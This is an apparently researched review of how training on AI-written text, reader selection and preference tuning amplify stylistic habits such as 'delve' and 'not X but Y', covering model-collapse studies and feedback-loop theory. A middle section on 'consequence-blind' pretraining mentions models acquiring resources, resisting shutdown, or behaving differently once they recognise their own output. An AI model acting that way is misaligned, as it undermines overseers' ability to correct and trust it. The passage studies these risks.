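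Falahati and colleagues instead suppose that each choice follows one of two tastes, picked at random. If the tastes are far enough apart, both styles survive, and each style's share approaches the share of choices made by the people who like it. If the tastes are closer, the model may converge on a compromise that is neither group's favourite, as happened in the study's simulations with artificial data.

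In the worked example, the outcome depends heavily on how strong the preferences are. Suppose some readers prefer hooked text two to one and the others prefer plain text equally strongly. If readers who prefer hooks make 60% of the choices, hooked text settles at 80%. If they make two thirds or more, plain text eventually disappears, even when readers who prefer it make a third of the choices. If both preferences are ten to one and readers who prefer hooks make 70% of the choices, hooked text settles at 74% and plain text survives. Mild preferences are therefore worse for a minority style than strong ones, because its supporters choose the majority's style more often.

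The result also changes when two groups select in turn. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who filters a model's outputs and a public that then decides which ones to share. When the two groups' favourites overlap, only outputs that both like best survive. Otherwise, the developer determines the range of outputs and the public selects within it. A style that pleases only one group can survive if the groups take turns choosing, but not if every text has to please both. Both situations probably occur with web text, since different readers choose different pages but a developer's filter applies to all of them.

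Changes in taste are harder to fit into the theory, which assumes a fixed r. If readers in the example became indifferent to hooks after five rounds, hooked text would stay at 78%, because the models would keep copying it in the same proportion. If readers instead began to prefer plain text two to one, another five rounds would bring the hooked share back to 10%. A convention could therefore outlast its popularity by many rounds, unless readers came to dislike it.

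Zhao and colleagues prove that without original data in the mix, a small change in r can completely change the final outcome. The share of hooked text eventually reaches 100% if it has a 1% advantage, but falls to zero if it has a 1% disadvantage. This sensitivity may not matter much in practice, because a 1% advantage would need more than 200 rounds to raise the hooked share from 10% to half. The theory's predictions for the first five or ten rounds are more useful than its predictions of the final outcome, and over that period the size of the selection weight matters more than its direction alone.

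Selection amplifies whatever it rewards, so it need not make writing worse. Riis shows that rewarding quality, correctness or novelty can preserve richer text.

### Two models that learn from each other

Web corpora mix text from many models. The people who choose one company's outputs may have different tastes from another company's users, and a developer usually cannot tell whose choices a page reflects. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, extend the theory to this situation by studying two models that train partly on each other's outputs. They find that increasing the share of human-selected data can make a model match its own users' preferences less well, whereas with a single model it always improves the match.

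Their CIFAR-10 experiment used two models, one with users who preferred warm-toned images and one with users who preferred cool-toned ones. An automatic colour score replaced real users. Each model initially trained on equal amounts of real and selected images. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images per round to the warm model's data, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. They repeated this with different amounts of material passing between the models.

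The extra selected images made the warm model's output warmer when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model. In a setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, they made the output less warm, because many of them came from the cool model and reflected its users' preference for cooler images. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither scored well, and extra selected data made little difference.

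The experiment is stronger evidence than the paper's main numerical example, in which a caption model and an image model influence each other. Selected captions push the caption model in a direction that should improve its score, but the combined effect on both models lowers that score. The calculation describes a point at which both models would stop changing, but with the numbers given, repeated training would never bring them there, because one kind of deviation grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time it passes through both models.

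Zhang and colleagues also prove that the two models do settle if both train on enough real data. The amount needed depends on how much each model's training data change when the models change.

The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each trained only on material from the other. Each model's score on its own task barely changed, but it improved, by its own scoring rule, on the kind of text the other model worked with. A model might therefore learn a habit from one genre and show little of it in another. Researchers looking for the influence of product pages on a model should ask it for product descriptions as well as essays.

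The results weaken one part of the amplification argument, the single-model theory's claim that a convention spreads because a model's users like it. When models share data, a convention can spread in a model whose own users dislike it if other models' users supply enough of the selected text. A company that found its users disliked "not X but Y" therefore could not rule out selection as a cause of its model's frequent use of the construction.

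The reversal depends on conflicting tastes, though. If nearly all readers respond to hooks the same way, data from other models pushes in the same direction, so sharing it does nothing to stop the amplification. The study also covers only two models, whereas a web corpus contains text from many models and from people who used no model.

### Training that ignores consequences

The loop also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that pretraining on human text is "consequence-blind". During pretraining, a model predicts text that already exists, so its prediction doesn't affect what comes next in the document. The training therefore rewards only accuracy, not any effect the model's words might have on readers or later events.

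A model that ignores the effects of its outputs may still be able to think ahead. To predict the next move in a recorded chess game, it may have to work out how the opponent would reply several moves later. But it gains nothing by predicting a move that would make the rest of the game simpler, because the players have already made their moves. The post argues that ignoring these effects probably makes alignment easier. Such a model has no reason to acquire resources or resist shutdown as a means to some other goal, although it can still imitate characters who do these things.

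The argument assumes that the training data don't depend on what the model writes. This assumption partly fails once people publish a model's outputs and developers collect them for training. Each training run still rewards a model only for accurate imitation, not for having written something popular. But popular outputs have more influence on the next model, so over several rounds the series of models can change as if someone had trained it to write text that people publish.

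The post says it is unclear, in theory or in practice, how this affects what a model learns. One concern is that a model may recognise that it is predicting its own output and start to behave differently. The post reports that larger models often notice they are generating text, but gives no measurements. In the comments, one reader doubted this and asked for examples, and another said they had seen it too but were not allowed to share the outputs. The amplification that Ferbach and colleagues describe does not require this awareness, because people make all the choices and the model only has to imitate the results.

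The post is itself an example of the text the theory describes. According to a note at the end, a person supplied the ideas, but GPT-4 wrote most of the words, and the person selected among its outputs with a tool called Loom. The post is now on the public web, where developers can collect it to train other models.

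## The case that text independent of the model keeps the loop in check

Selected model text can take over only if it displaces all other text in the corpus. In the worked example, the hooked share would have approached 100%, but keeping original human text as half of every corpus held it at 25%. The broader argument is that the loop limits itself as long as each new model also learns from text that earlier models did not influence, because that text keeps pulling the model back. Much of the evidence comes from research on model collapse, where two experiments from 2024 seemed to contradict each other.

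### Replacing old data or keeping it

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation for each passage, trained the next model on those continuations alone, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. These models increasingly wrote text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. Many people took the paper, published in *Nature*, as a warning that AI-written web pages would ruin future models.

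In the same paper, the models' performance fell only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original articles. But these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested that effect more directly. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The new stories either replaced the old ones or were added to a growing pool that still included the originals. Replacing the old stories made each model worse at predicting the original kind of story, while adding to them left the models as good as before or slightly better.

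The growing pool also gave later models more text to learn from, which could have explained the difference. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version in which the newest model wrote all the training text but the amount grew just as fast. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

Their mathematical analysis uses a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If the newest model writes an ever larger dataset, the total grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which rises more slowly but has no limit. If all the data accumulate, it grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

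Models can still get worse in some ways when their average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can also let so much model output build up in the pool that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone.

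Part of the disagreement was over what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one study of generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study counted any rise in error as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

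Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to delete all their old data, so the most alarming experiments are a poor guide to future models. But they consider the loss of rare material a real threat. Their argument about deletion seems right for web corpora, which have grown from one generation of models to the next. It concerns whether models stay competent, though, and a competent model can still write "not X but Y" far too often.

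Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, summarise the many proposed ways to prevent collapse as practical advice: keep some human text in every round, limit the share of synthetic text, record where each text came from, and return to an earlier model if variety falls. Without citing an experiment for the numbers, they suggest limiting synthetic data to 60–90% for low-risk creative work, 30–50% for models that follow instructions, and 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning.

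The advice is easiest to follow when a developer generates the synthetic text and so knows how much there is. Text from the web usually comes with no record of whether a model wrote it. Xie and Hu acknowledge that relying on real data does not scale, because good human text is limited and expensive.

### How the stable signal limits feedback

Hardt explains in general terms why a little independent data can help a lot. One of his examples is a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which the site doesn't control. It also depends on the prediction, because the site displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them.

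Suppose that average watch time is s + β · (current prediction), where s is the stable signal and β is the feedback strength. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average, so

next model = s + β · (current model).

To find where this settles, set the next model equal to the current one and call both m. Then m = s + βm, which gives

m = s ÷ (1 − β).

If β is between 0 and 1, the distance from this point is multiplied by β in every round, wherever the first model started. The point also equals the sum s + βs + β²s + …. The first term is the direct effect of the stable signal, the second is the part of that effect that returns after one round, and so on.

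The earlier invented example, in which models triple the rate of "not X but Y" and write a fifth of the corpus, follows this rule. There, s is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times the human rate and β is 0.6, so the models' rate settles at 2.4 ÷ 0.4 = 6 times the human rate.

If β is 1 or more, each round returns at least as much as it received, and the series grows without limit. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the best prediction is the average divided by 1 + δ, so

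next model = (s + β · current model) ÷ (1 + δ).

The pattern's rate settles at s ÷ (1 + δ − β) as long as β is less than 1 + δ. In the version of the example where models write two fifths of the corpus, s is 1.8 and β is 1.2, so without a penalty the rate grows without limit. A penalty of δ = 1 halves every prediction, and the rate then settles at 1.8 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25 times the human rate.

The penalty changes the size of predictions, so Hardt claims only that the direction of the stable signal survives. For the video site, the predictions eventually rank videos by quality, even if the predicted watch times are wrong. In one of Hardt's examples, a platform's display ranking determines 90% of a click and quality only 10%. Retraining still settles on quality, but with β = 0.9 it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the initial error.

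The ranking is guaranteed to hold only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt also works out the case where β differs between items, and there the result need not be proportional to the stable signal. This matters for style because models exaggerate some patterns and not others. Suppose that models in the two-fifths example reproduced a second pattern at exactly the rate in their corpus. The same penalty would stop runaway growth but would not restore the human balance between patterns. It would push the second pattern down to 0.375 times its human rate and leave "Not X but Y" at 2.25 times its own, a sixfold difference.

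### How much human text is enough

Hardt treats language models separately, as systems that learn the probability of each next word. In each round, a share λ of the training text comes from the latest model, and the rest comes from a fixed source of high-quality real text. Assuming that there is unlimited text and that the model learns its word frequencies perfectly,

next model = (1 − λ) · real text + λ · current model.

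Here s is (1 − λ) times the real text and β is λ. Dividing s by 1 − β gives the real text, so the models converge to it exactly, with no amplification. Any fixed share of real text is enough, although convergence is slow when the share is small. If three quarters of each corpus comes from the latest model, about 90% of the original difference from the real text disappears in eight rounds. At 95%, removing half of the difference takes about 14 rounds.

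Hardt proves that the models still converge even if the share of real text shrinks toward zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough that the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, and half of the original difference remains forever.

Keeping all the old data makes convergence much slower in this model, which is surprising after Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results. Suppose a tenth of the text added in each round is real. If each model trains only on the newest mixture, the original difference halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps everything in one pool, the number of rounds must increase roughly a thousandfold to halve the difference. This is because old model text stays in the pool and each new batch of real text is a smaller part of the total.

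The two results concern different problems. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models learned from limited samples and made new errors in every round, which the older data diluted. Hardt assumes unlimited text and perfect learning, so no new errors arise and only a difference that existed at the start remains. Accumulating data can therefore stop new errors from building up while preserving old ones. If a company's archive contains a lot of text from an early chatbot that overused "delve", keeping the archive also keeps that habit in the training data.

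*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of perfect learning. It allows for training errors and for temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely words when it writes. A temperature of 0.5, for instance, squares the odds, so two phrases with predicted probabilities of 60% and 40% appear about 69% and 31% of the time in the model's output. A model can therefore exaggerate a common form even if it has learned the correct frequencies.

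Marchi and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than an earlier analysis implied. That analysis measured the straight-line distance between two sets of word probabilities, which becomes misleading with a large vocabulary. Suppose one text uses half of a 40,000-word vocabulary evenly and another uses the other half evenly. They share no words, yet the distance between them is only 0.01. A guarantee that a model will stay within a small straight-line distance of human text therefore means little. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which puts texts with no words in common as far apart as possible, whatever the vocabulary size.

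The result guarantees that models won't collapse if the corpus contains enough human text, but it does not show that they collapse with less. At the usual sampling temperature of 1, the ratio of human to model text must exceed 1 divided by the probability of the rarest possible output. If that probability is one in a million, the guarantee requires more than a million words of human text for every word from a model. Small models remained usable in the experiments with far less, so the guarantee is a poor guide to how much human text a developer needs, though it does show that rare forms are the hardest to protect.

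### Rare words and deeper structure

Riis examines how rare forms disappear. The theory uses n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words by counting what followed them in the corpus. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, but their behaviour over many rounds can be calculated exactly.

The loss starts when a batch of generated text happens to omit a rare word. If that batch replaces the whole corpus, a simple model trained on it can never produce the word again. Riis tested this on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using models that predicted each word from the two before it. After 12 rounds of complete replacement, 41% to 47% of each author's distinct words survived, along with 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. When each round kept half of the existing text, 81% to 84% of the words survived.

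Phrases disappear faster than words because a phrase survives only if all its words survive in the same order. When the model no longer has data on the two preceding words, it falls back on one, or on overall word frequency. Its writing remains fluent but becomes more generic.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a series of models takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurred 100 times should last about ten times as long as one that occurred ten times.

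Chance has almost no effect on common patterns in a large corpus. By Riis's formula for random changes, if a pattern occurs once per thousand words and models write a billion new words, its rate typically changes by only about 0.1% of its current value in a round.

Riis's other main result is that if people choose to publish text that reflects what is already in the corpus, the corpus becomes "shallow", meaning that a model with a short memory can reproduce all its patterns. For example, a model trained on the repeating sequence 001001001 that sees only the previous digit learns that 1 is always followed by 0, and that 0 is followed equally often by 0 and 1. It will sometimes write 000, which never occurs in the original. Once its output replaces the original, the text no longer follows the rule that every third digit is a 1.

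Publication can also depend on a standard, such as correctness, quality or novelty. A mathematical proof, for instance, must be valid as a whole, and a model that uses only a few words of context can't ensure that. Riis proves that a corpus can keep its deeper structure if the standard requires structure that a short-memory model cannot produce.

Riis simulated the two kinds of publication over 40 generations, using an alphabet of five symbols, and measured how many extra bits are needed to encode a block of five symbols on the assumption that a short-memory model wrote it. This divergence fell almost to zero when publication recycled the existing corpus, but settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, when publication followed a standard.

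The simulation is limited evidence for the value of quality standards, because nothing in it judged quality, correctness or novelty. In the run with a standard, 80% of each new corpus was drawn from a fixed set of probabilities that Riis had randomly generated for five-symbol blocks. The structure survived because most of the text came from a source that the models couldn't change. That source was a stable signal in Hardt's sense, and it worked even though its content was arbitrary.

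Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested a real quality filter on much larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those they kept. They kept all the passages in one condition and a random 70% in another. In the third, they kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest, based on whether the passages were consistent and whether a reader could answer questions about them or summarise them accurately.

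One measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. For LLaMA-2, the score started at 0.41 and rose at first in every condition. By the tenth round it had fallen to 0.31 without a filter and 0.33 with the random filter, but was still 0.48 with the quality filter. This supports Riis's claim that a standard can preserve structure, although here too the standard came from outside the loop, because the larger model never changed.

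The writing still changed with the filter in place. Human text scored 0.43 on average, so the filtered text was more regular than human writing. Irregular verb forms became 15% less common with the filter and 43% less common without it. In the unfiltered text, "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third round.

Without a filter, constructions that depend on context disappeared first, including rhetorical questions and clefts such as "It was Mary who left", which emphasise a contrast. "Not X but Y" also marks a contrast. If it behaves like a cleft, training on unselected model text should make it rarer, so chatbots' frequent use of it probably has another cause. The comparison is only suggestive, because common constructions survived much better than rare ones.

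### When the stable signal is itself optimised

In these theories, a source is stable if the models don't influence it, whatever its quality. Marchi and colleagues say in a footnote that their "human data" can be any data from a fixed outside source. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the language models being trained stayed close to AI-written text.

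Human writing already optimised for clicks or grants would keep the loop in check as well as other human writing. By 2020, 97% of the NIH-funded abstracts that Millar and colleagues studied contained at least one promotional adjective. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so all of this language counts as independent of the model. Adding more such abstracts to a corpus would protect a model from collapse, but would also teach it to call things "novel" and "crucial".

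Hardt's formula suggests that, over many rounds, the models would come to use such a convention at a rate of s ÷ (1 − β), where s is the rate they learn from human text. This is an inference, because Hardt does not apply the formula to optimised writing. With β = 0.6, the loop multiplies s by 2.5. If competition for readers had already doubled the human rate of a pattern, s would be twice as large, and so would the rate at which the models settle.

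Whether the result exceeds the human rate depends on how closely models match the rates in their corpus. Let g be a model's rate for a pattern divided by the rate in its corpus, and let λ again be the share of the corpus that models wrote. Then s is g(1 − λ) times the human rate, and β is gλ. The table shows the rate at which the models settle, in multiples of the human rate.

| Model's rate ÷ corpus rate (g) | No model text in corpus | One fifth model text | Two fifths model text |
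|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | no limit |

If models produce a pattern as often as it appears in their training data, the loop does not amplify it, however much model text the corpus contains. The loop amplifies a pattern only when something else, such as a low temperature, people's choices among outputs, or preference tuning, already exaggerates it. Patterns that models underuse become rarer.

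Both effects could occur for the same pattern in different genres. In Boggia's counts, Claude models used "not X but Y" 2.25 times as often as humans in speeches, but 0.16 times as often in informal answers. If each new model multiplied the rate in its training text by the same ratio, and models wrote a fifth of that text in each genre, the models' speeches would settle at 3.3 times the human rate and their informal answers at 0.13 times. A study that averaged the two genres could miss both changes.

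The calculation also assumes that people don't copy the models. Suppose that g is 3, models write a fifth of the corpus, and people's use of the pattern rises by a tenth of the models' excess over the original human rate. This imitation raises β from 0.6 to 0.84, and the models settle at 13.5 times the original human rate instead of 6 times. When β is high, a small amount of imitation can matter more than a large change in the stable signal.

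The stable signal can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a new search algorithm or a change in fashion. Hardt shows that if s moves to a new level and β stays below 1, the models follow. With β = 0.6, about 8% of the original difference would remain after five rounds. The selection theory predicts that if the corpus contains no independent text, models will keep using a convention at the same rate when readers merely become indifferent to it. If writers abandoned a once-popular convention and later base models soon did the same, that would be evidence that independent text was holding the loop in check.

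## The case that preference tuning, not the corpus, produces the habits

Models may overuse "delve" and "not X but Y" because the people who rate their answers during preference tuning like those forms. If so, cleaning the corpus would not remove the habits. Preference tuning, like repeated selection, multiplies the odds of the forms raters prefer, so even a slight bias that no rater notices could become obvious in the model's writing.

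### The search for the source of "delve"

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) started with 50 words that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", significantly more often than the human authors had.

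The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific preprints than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just copying the frequencies in its corpus. They were also not especially common in any national variety of English, although some commentators had suggested that raters in countries such as Nigeria introduced them. This second check is weak because most of the national samples contained about a million words. Even in PubMed abstracts in 2020, "delve" occurred only 0.58 times per million words, so it might not appear in such a sample at all.

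Juzek and Ward also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a base model and a chat model trained further with fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured how predictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to each model, with lower scores for more predictable text. The base model's scores were almost equal, at 1.62 for human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. The chat model's scores were 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable to it. Both versions have the same architecture, which points to the later training as the cause. But the scores reflect all the wording in an abstract, and the 21 words may have contributed little to the difference.

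Finally, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the words. Overall they slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not significant. When "delve" was in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other abstract. The way the texts were written may partly explain these results, because ChatGPT had to include words such as "surpasses" even when they did not fit the study being described. The paper therefore left RLHF as a suspected cause, with some support from the Llama comparison but none from the raters' choices.

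### A second test with 400 participants

Juzek and Ward (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B Base and its tuned version, Instruct, the first half of each of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had both models write the rest. Meta tuned Llama 3 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from judges' choices without a separate reward model. "Underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the tuned model's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

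Some of these increases mean little. "Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million, but the 0.6 comes from only one or two uses. "Radar" made the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

To find out whether people like such words, Juzek and Ward had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. To avoid forcing words into the text, they paired existing versions of similar length, one with many of the words and one with few. They removed versions containing any of the 21 words from the first study, since participants might recognise "delve" as a sign of AI. Then 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, rated 30 pairs. AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, though usually for much less than the $15 an hour this study paid. The Reuters Institute puts their pay at under $2.

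Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings after excluding 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time, which the paper reports as highly significant (p < 0.01).

That test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 ratings and each pair received about 135. A second analysis allowed for this, but it tested whether the average differed from zero rather than from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. If participants had no preference, a result at least that far from 50% would occur about one time in eight. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a preference than the reported significance suggests.

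A preference of this size could still matter if it is real. Choosing one version 52.4% of the time means odds of 1.1 to 1. Under the RLHF formula, tuning raises that ratio to the power 1/*b*, where *b* is the penalty strength. Answers that use the words heavily become 2.6 times as likely relative to the others with *b* = 0.1, and 6.8 times as likely with *b* = 0.05.

"Nuanced" does not fit this explanation. When the version with more of the words included "nuanced", participants chose it 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Raters with that preference would have made "nuanced" rarer, but it increased more than any other word. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the experiment and suggest that participants had come to see the word as a sign of AI. If they are right, the choices of people recruited after chatbots became popular are poor evidence of what raters liked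 when companies tuned the first ones.

### What judges reward in "not X but Y"

Boggia thinks RLHF is probably the decisive cause of the "not X but Y" habit, because raters like answers that sound confident and a correction sounds confident. Boggia admits that this is an inference. The inference extends Juzek and Ward's findings from single words to a whole construction, and Boggia did not compare base and tuned models.

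Peng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". They took answers containing the pattern and edited each one to read "Y, not X", leaving the rest unchanged. Five publicly available reward models then scored both versions. Excluding ties, three of them preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of comparisons, even when the context did not call for a correction. The fourth had a weaker preference, and the fifth favoured the reversed order. Among pairs with equal scores for general quality, the same three models still preferred "not X, but Y" in 73% to 78% of cases.

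Two chatbots also acted as judges, comparing the original answers with versions that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, when nothing in the context had suggested X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the originals 0.63 on average and GPT-6.1-sol scored them 0.52. Neither scored the originals higher when the correction was useful. A model trained on such judges' preferences would learn to use the pattern without learning when to use it. That matches the commercial models' writing, in which 52.8% of the classified uses were correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% in a sample of 33 human uses.

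The study does not show that the companies' own reward models have this bias. OpenAI's account of the goblins is better evidence on that point, because the company examined a reward it had used. OpenAI also reports that mentions of goblins increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy personality, although only answers written with that personality earned the reward. A preference that judges apply to one kind of answer can therefore change a model's writing in other answers.

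### Base models and their tuned versions

If tuning produces the habits, base models should write more like people than their tuned versions do. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares models' continuations of 500 British texts, from news reports to romance fiction, with the real ones. The researchers gave the models the first 500 words of each text and scored the continuations on six scales, which combine 67 grammatical features to measure qualities such as how narrative or informal a text is.

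The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. On average, its style differed from theirs about as much as the two halves of a human text differed from each other. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, also did well. The tuned version of Llama used nearly the same style to continue some quite different texts. The comparison is not entirely fair because the base models just continued the text, while the tuned models needed an instruction to write at least 5,000 words in the same style.

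Individual phrases show a similar difference. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček report that "a testament to the" never occurs in the human texts but occurs 163 times per million words in the AI texts. The phrase is rare or absent in the base models' writing but appears in the writing of tuned models from several companies. The researchers suggest that companies fine-tune models on answers written by other models, which would let the phrase spread even if no rater liked it.

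*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) concludes the opposite, that tuning neither creates the AI style nor makes it worse. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headers, lists and "delve into", and divided each model's rate by the rate in a corpus of human writing. The table shows the average of these ratios for four models before and after tuning.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version | p-value |
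|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled for three of the four models, but none of the changes is statistically significant. That does not show that tuning has no effect, because with only 24 features, whose ratios vary enormously, the test could easily miss a large change. The tuned OLMo model wrote headers at about 2,100 times the corpus rate, which accounts for most of its average.

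Mahapatra proposes an alternative explanation, that people ask chatbots for a narrow range of texts. All 15 prompts in the study were for explanatory essays, while the human corpora contained documents of every kind. Essays probably have more headers and more uses of "in conclusion" than the average document, so a model that imitated human essays perfectly would still seem to overuse them. Mahapatra adds that these features reinforce themselves, since a model that has started a list tends to continue it. Both effects are plausible, and the first is a good reason to compare models with human writing in the same genre.

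Mahapatra also tried changing pretraining by rewarding small models for spreading their predictions over more possible words. The strongest setting moved the average ratio from 0.63 to 0.78, where 1 would match the corpus. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 48 to 787. An average near 1 can also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. The experiment shows that the pretraining objective can affect style, but not that it explains chatbots' habits.

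One of Mahapatra's results is harder to explain by preference tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at about 178 times the corpus rate, more than any other model in the study, tuned or not.

### Example answers or ratings

Most comparisons of base and tuned models cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Juzek and Ward attribute the difference between the two Llama models to the judges' choices, reasoning that fine-tuning on instructions is not known to cause word overuse. But Peng and colleagues followed open models through training and found that both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning tended to make "not X, but Y" more common, which makes that assumption doubtful.

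*The One-Word Census* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on examples contributed most to a related habit, different models giving the same answers. The study tested 105 models with requests such as "Pick a word". For OLMo 3.1 32B, the distance from the other models' answers fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, a larger drop than at any later stage. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned model did. Part of the change came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The study also did not count stylistic patterns in longer texts.

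Boggia's attempts to remove "not X but Y" from Italian text also suggest that examples can have a large effect. DPO on 570 pairs of answers increased the pattern from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on plain answers from 797 pairs reduced it from 75.4 to 1.7. These were small pilots with different training sets, so they do not show that examples generally affect style more than preferences do.

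The distinction matters because other models often write the fine-tuning examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one version of OLMo 3 learned from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. As with the goblins, a feedback loop can therefore run through fine-tuning data. Neither removing AI-assisted pages from the pretraining corpus nor hiring raters with different tastes would stop it.

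### Where the judges' taste comes from

Even if ratings do cause the habits, the raters may have learned their preferences from existing human writing. Almost all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Researchers say models overuse "crucial" and "pivotal", which are also among the promotional adjectives that spread through grant abstracts between 1985 and 2020. A rater used to seeing successful work described with these words may take them as a sign of quality.

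Juzek and Ward suggest that raters skimming unfamiliar text rely on such signs because judging the content takes longer. They also note that raters tend to be young and may prefer words that are coming into fashion. Their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, preference tuning is another way optimised writing shapes models, and would remain so even if the developer removed all such writing from the corpus.

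Talkie, a language model trained on English text from before 1931, is close to a test of tuning with a clean corpus. Its developers first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from sources such as etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. They then used DPO with a language model as the judge. After this kind of training, a smaller version was "speaking in listicles", according to the developers, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Apart from any modern text that slipped in by accident, the corpus contained no chatbot answers or web articles, so the habit almost certainly came from tuning.

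The developers give no counts, but this is probably the best evidence that tuning can create a modern habit that didn't come from the corpus. The judge was itself a modern language model, and its preferences presumably came from modern text and its own tuning. When models judge their successors, a habit can therefore pass from one generation to the next without appearing in any pretraining corpus.

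The corpus still matters when a model is tuned. Tuning multiplies the base model's odds of using a pattern, so the result depends on how often the base model used it. If judges' preferences triple those odds, a base model that uses the pattern in 10% of its answers would use it in 25% after tuning. If AI-assisted text in the next corpus raised the base rate to 20%, the same preferences would lead to a rate of 43% after tuning. The corpus and the judges would then both contribute to the habit.

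### A comparison that could separate the causes

Comparing a base model with its tuned version was more informative when base models were trained on almost no AI-written text. Milička and colleagues liken davinci-002, whose training data end in June 2021, to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the air. Newer base models may have been trained on the output of older tuned models, so the comparison can mislead researchers.

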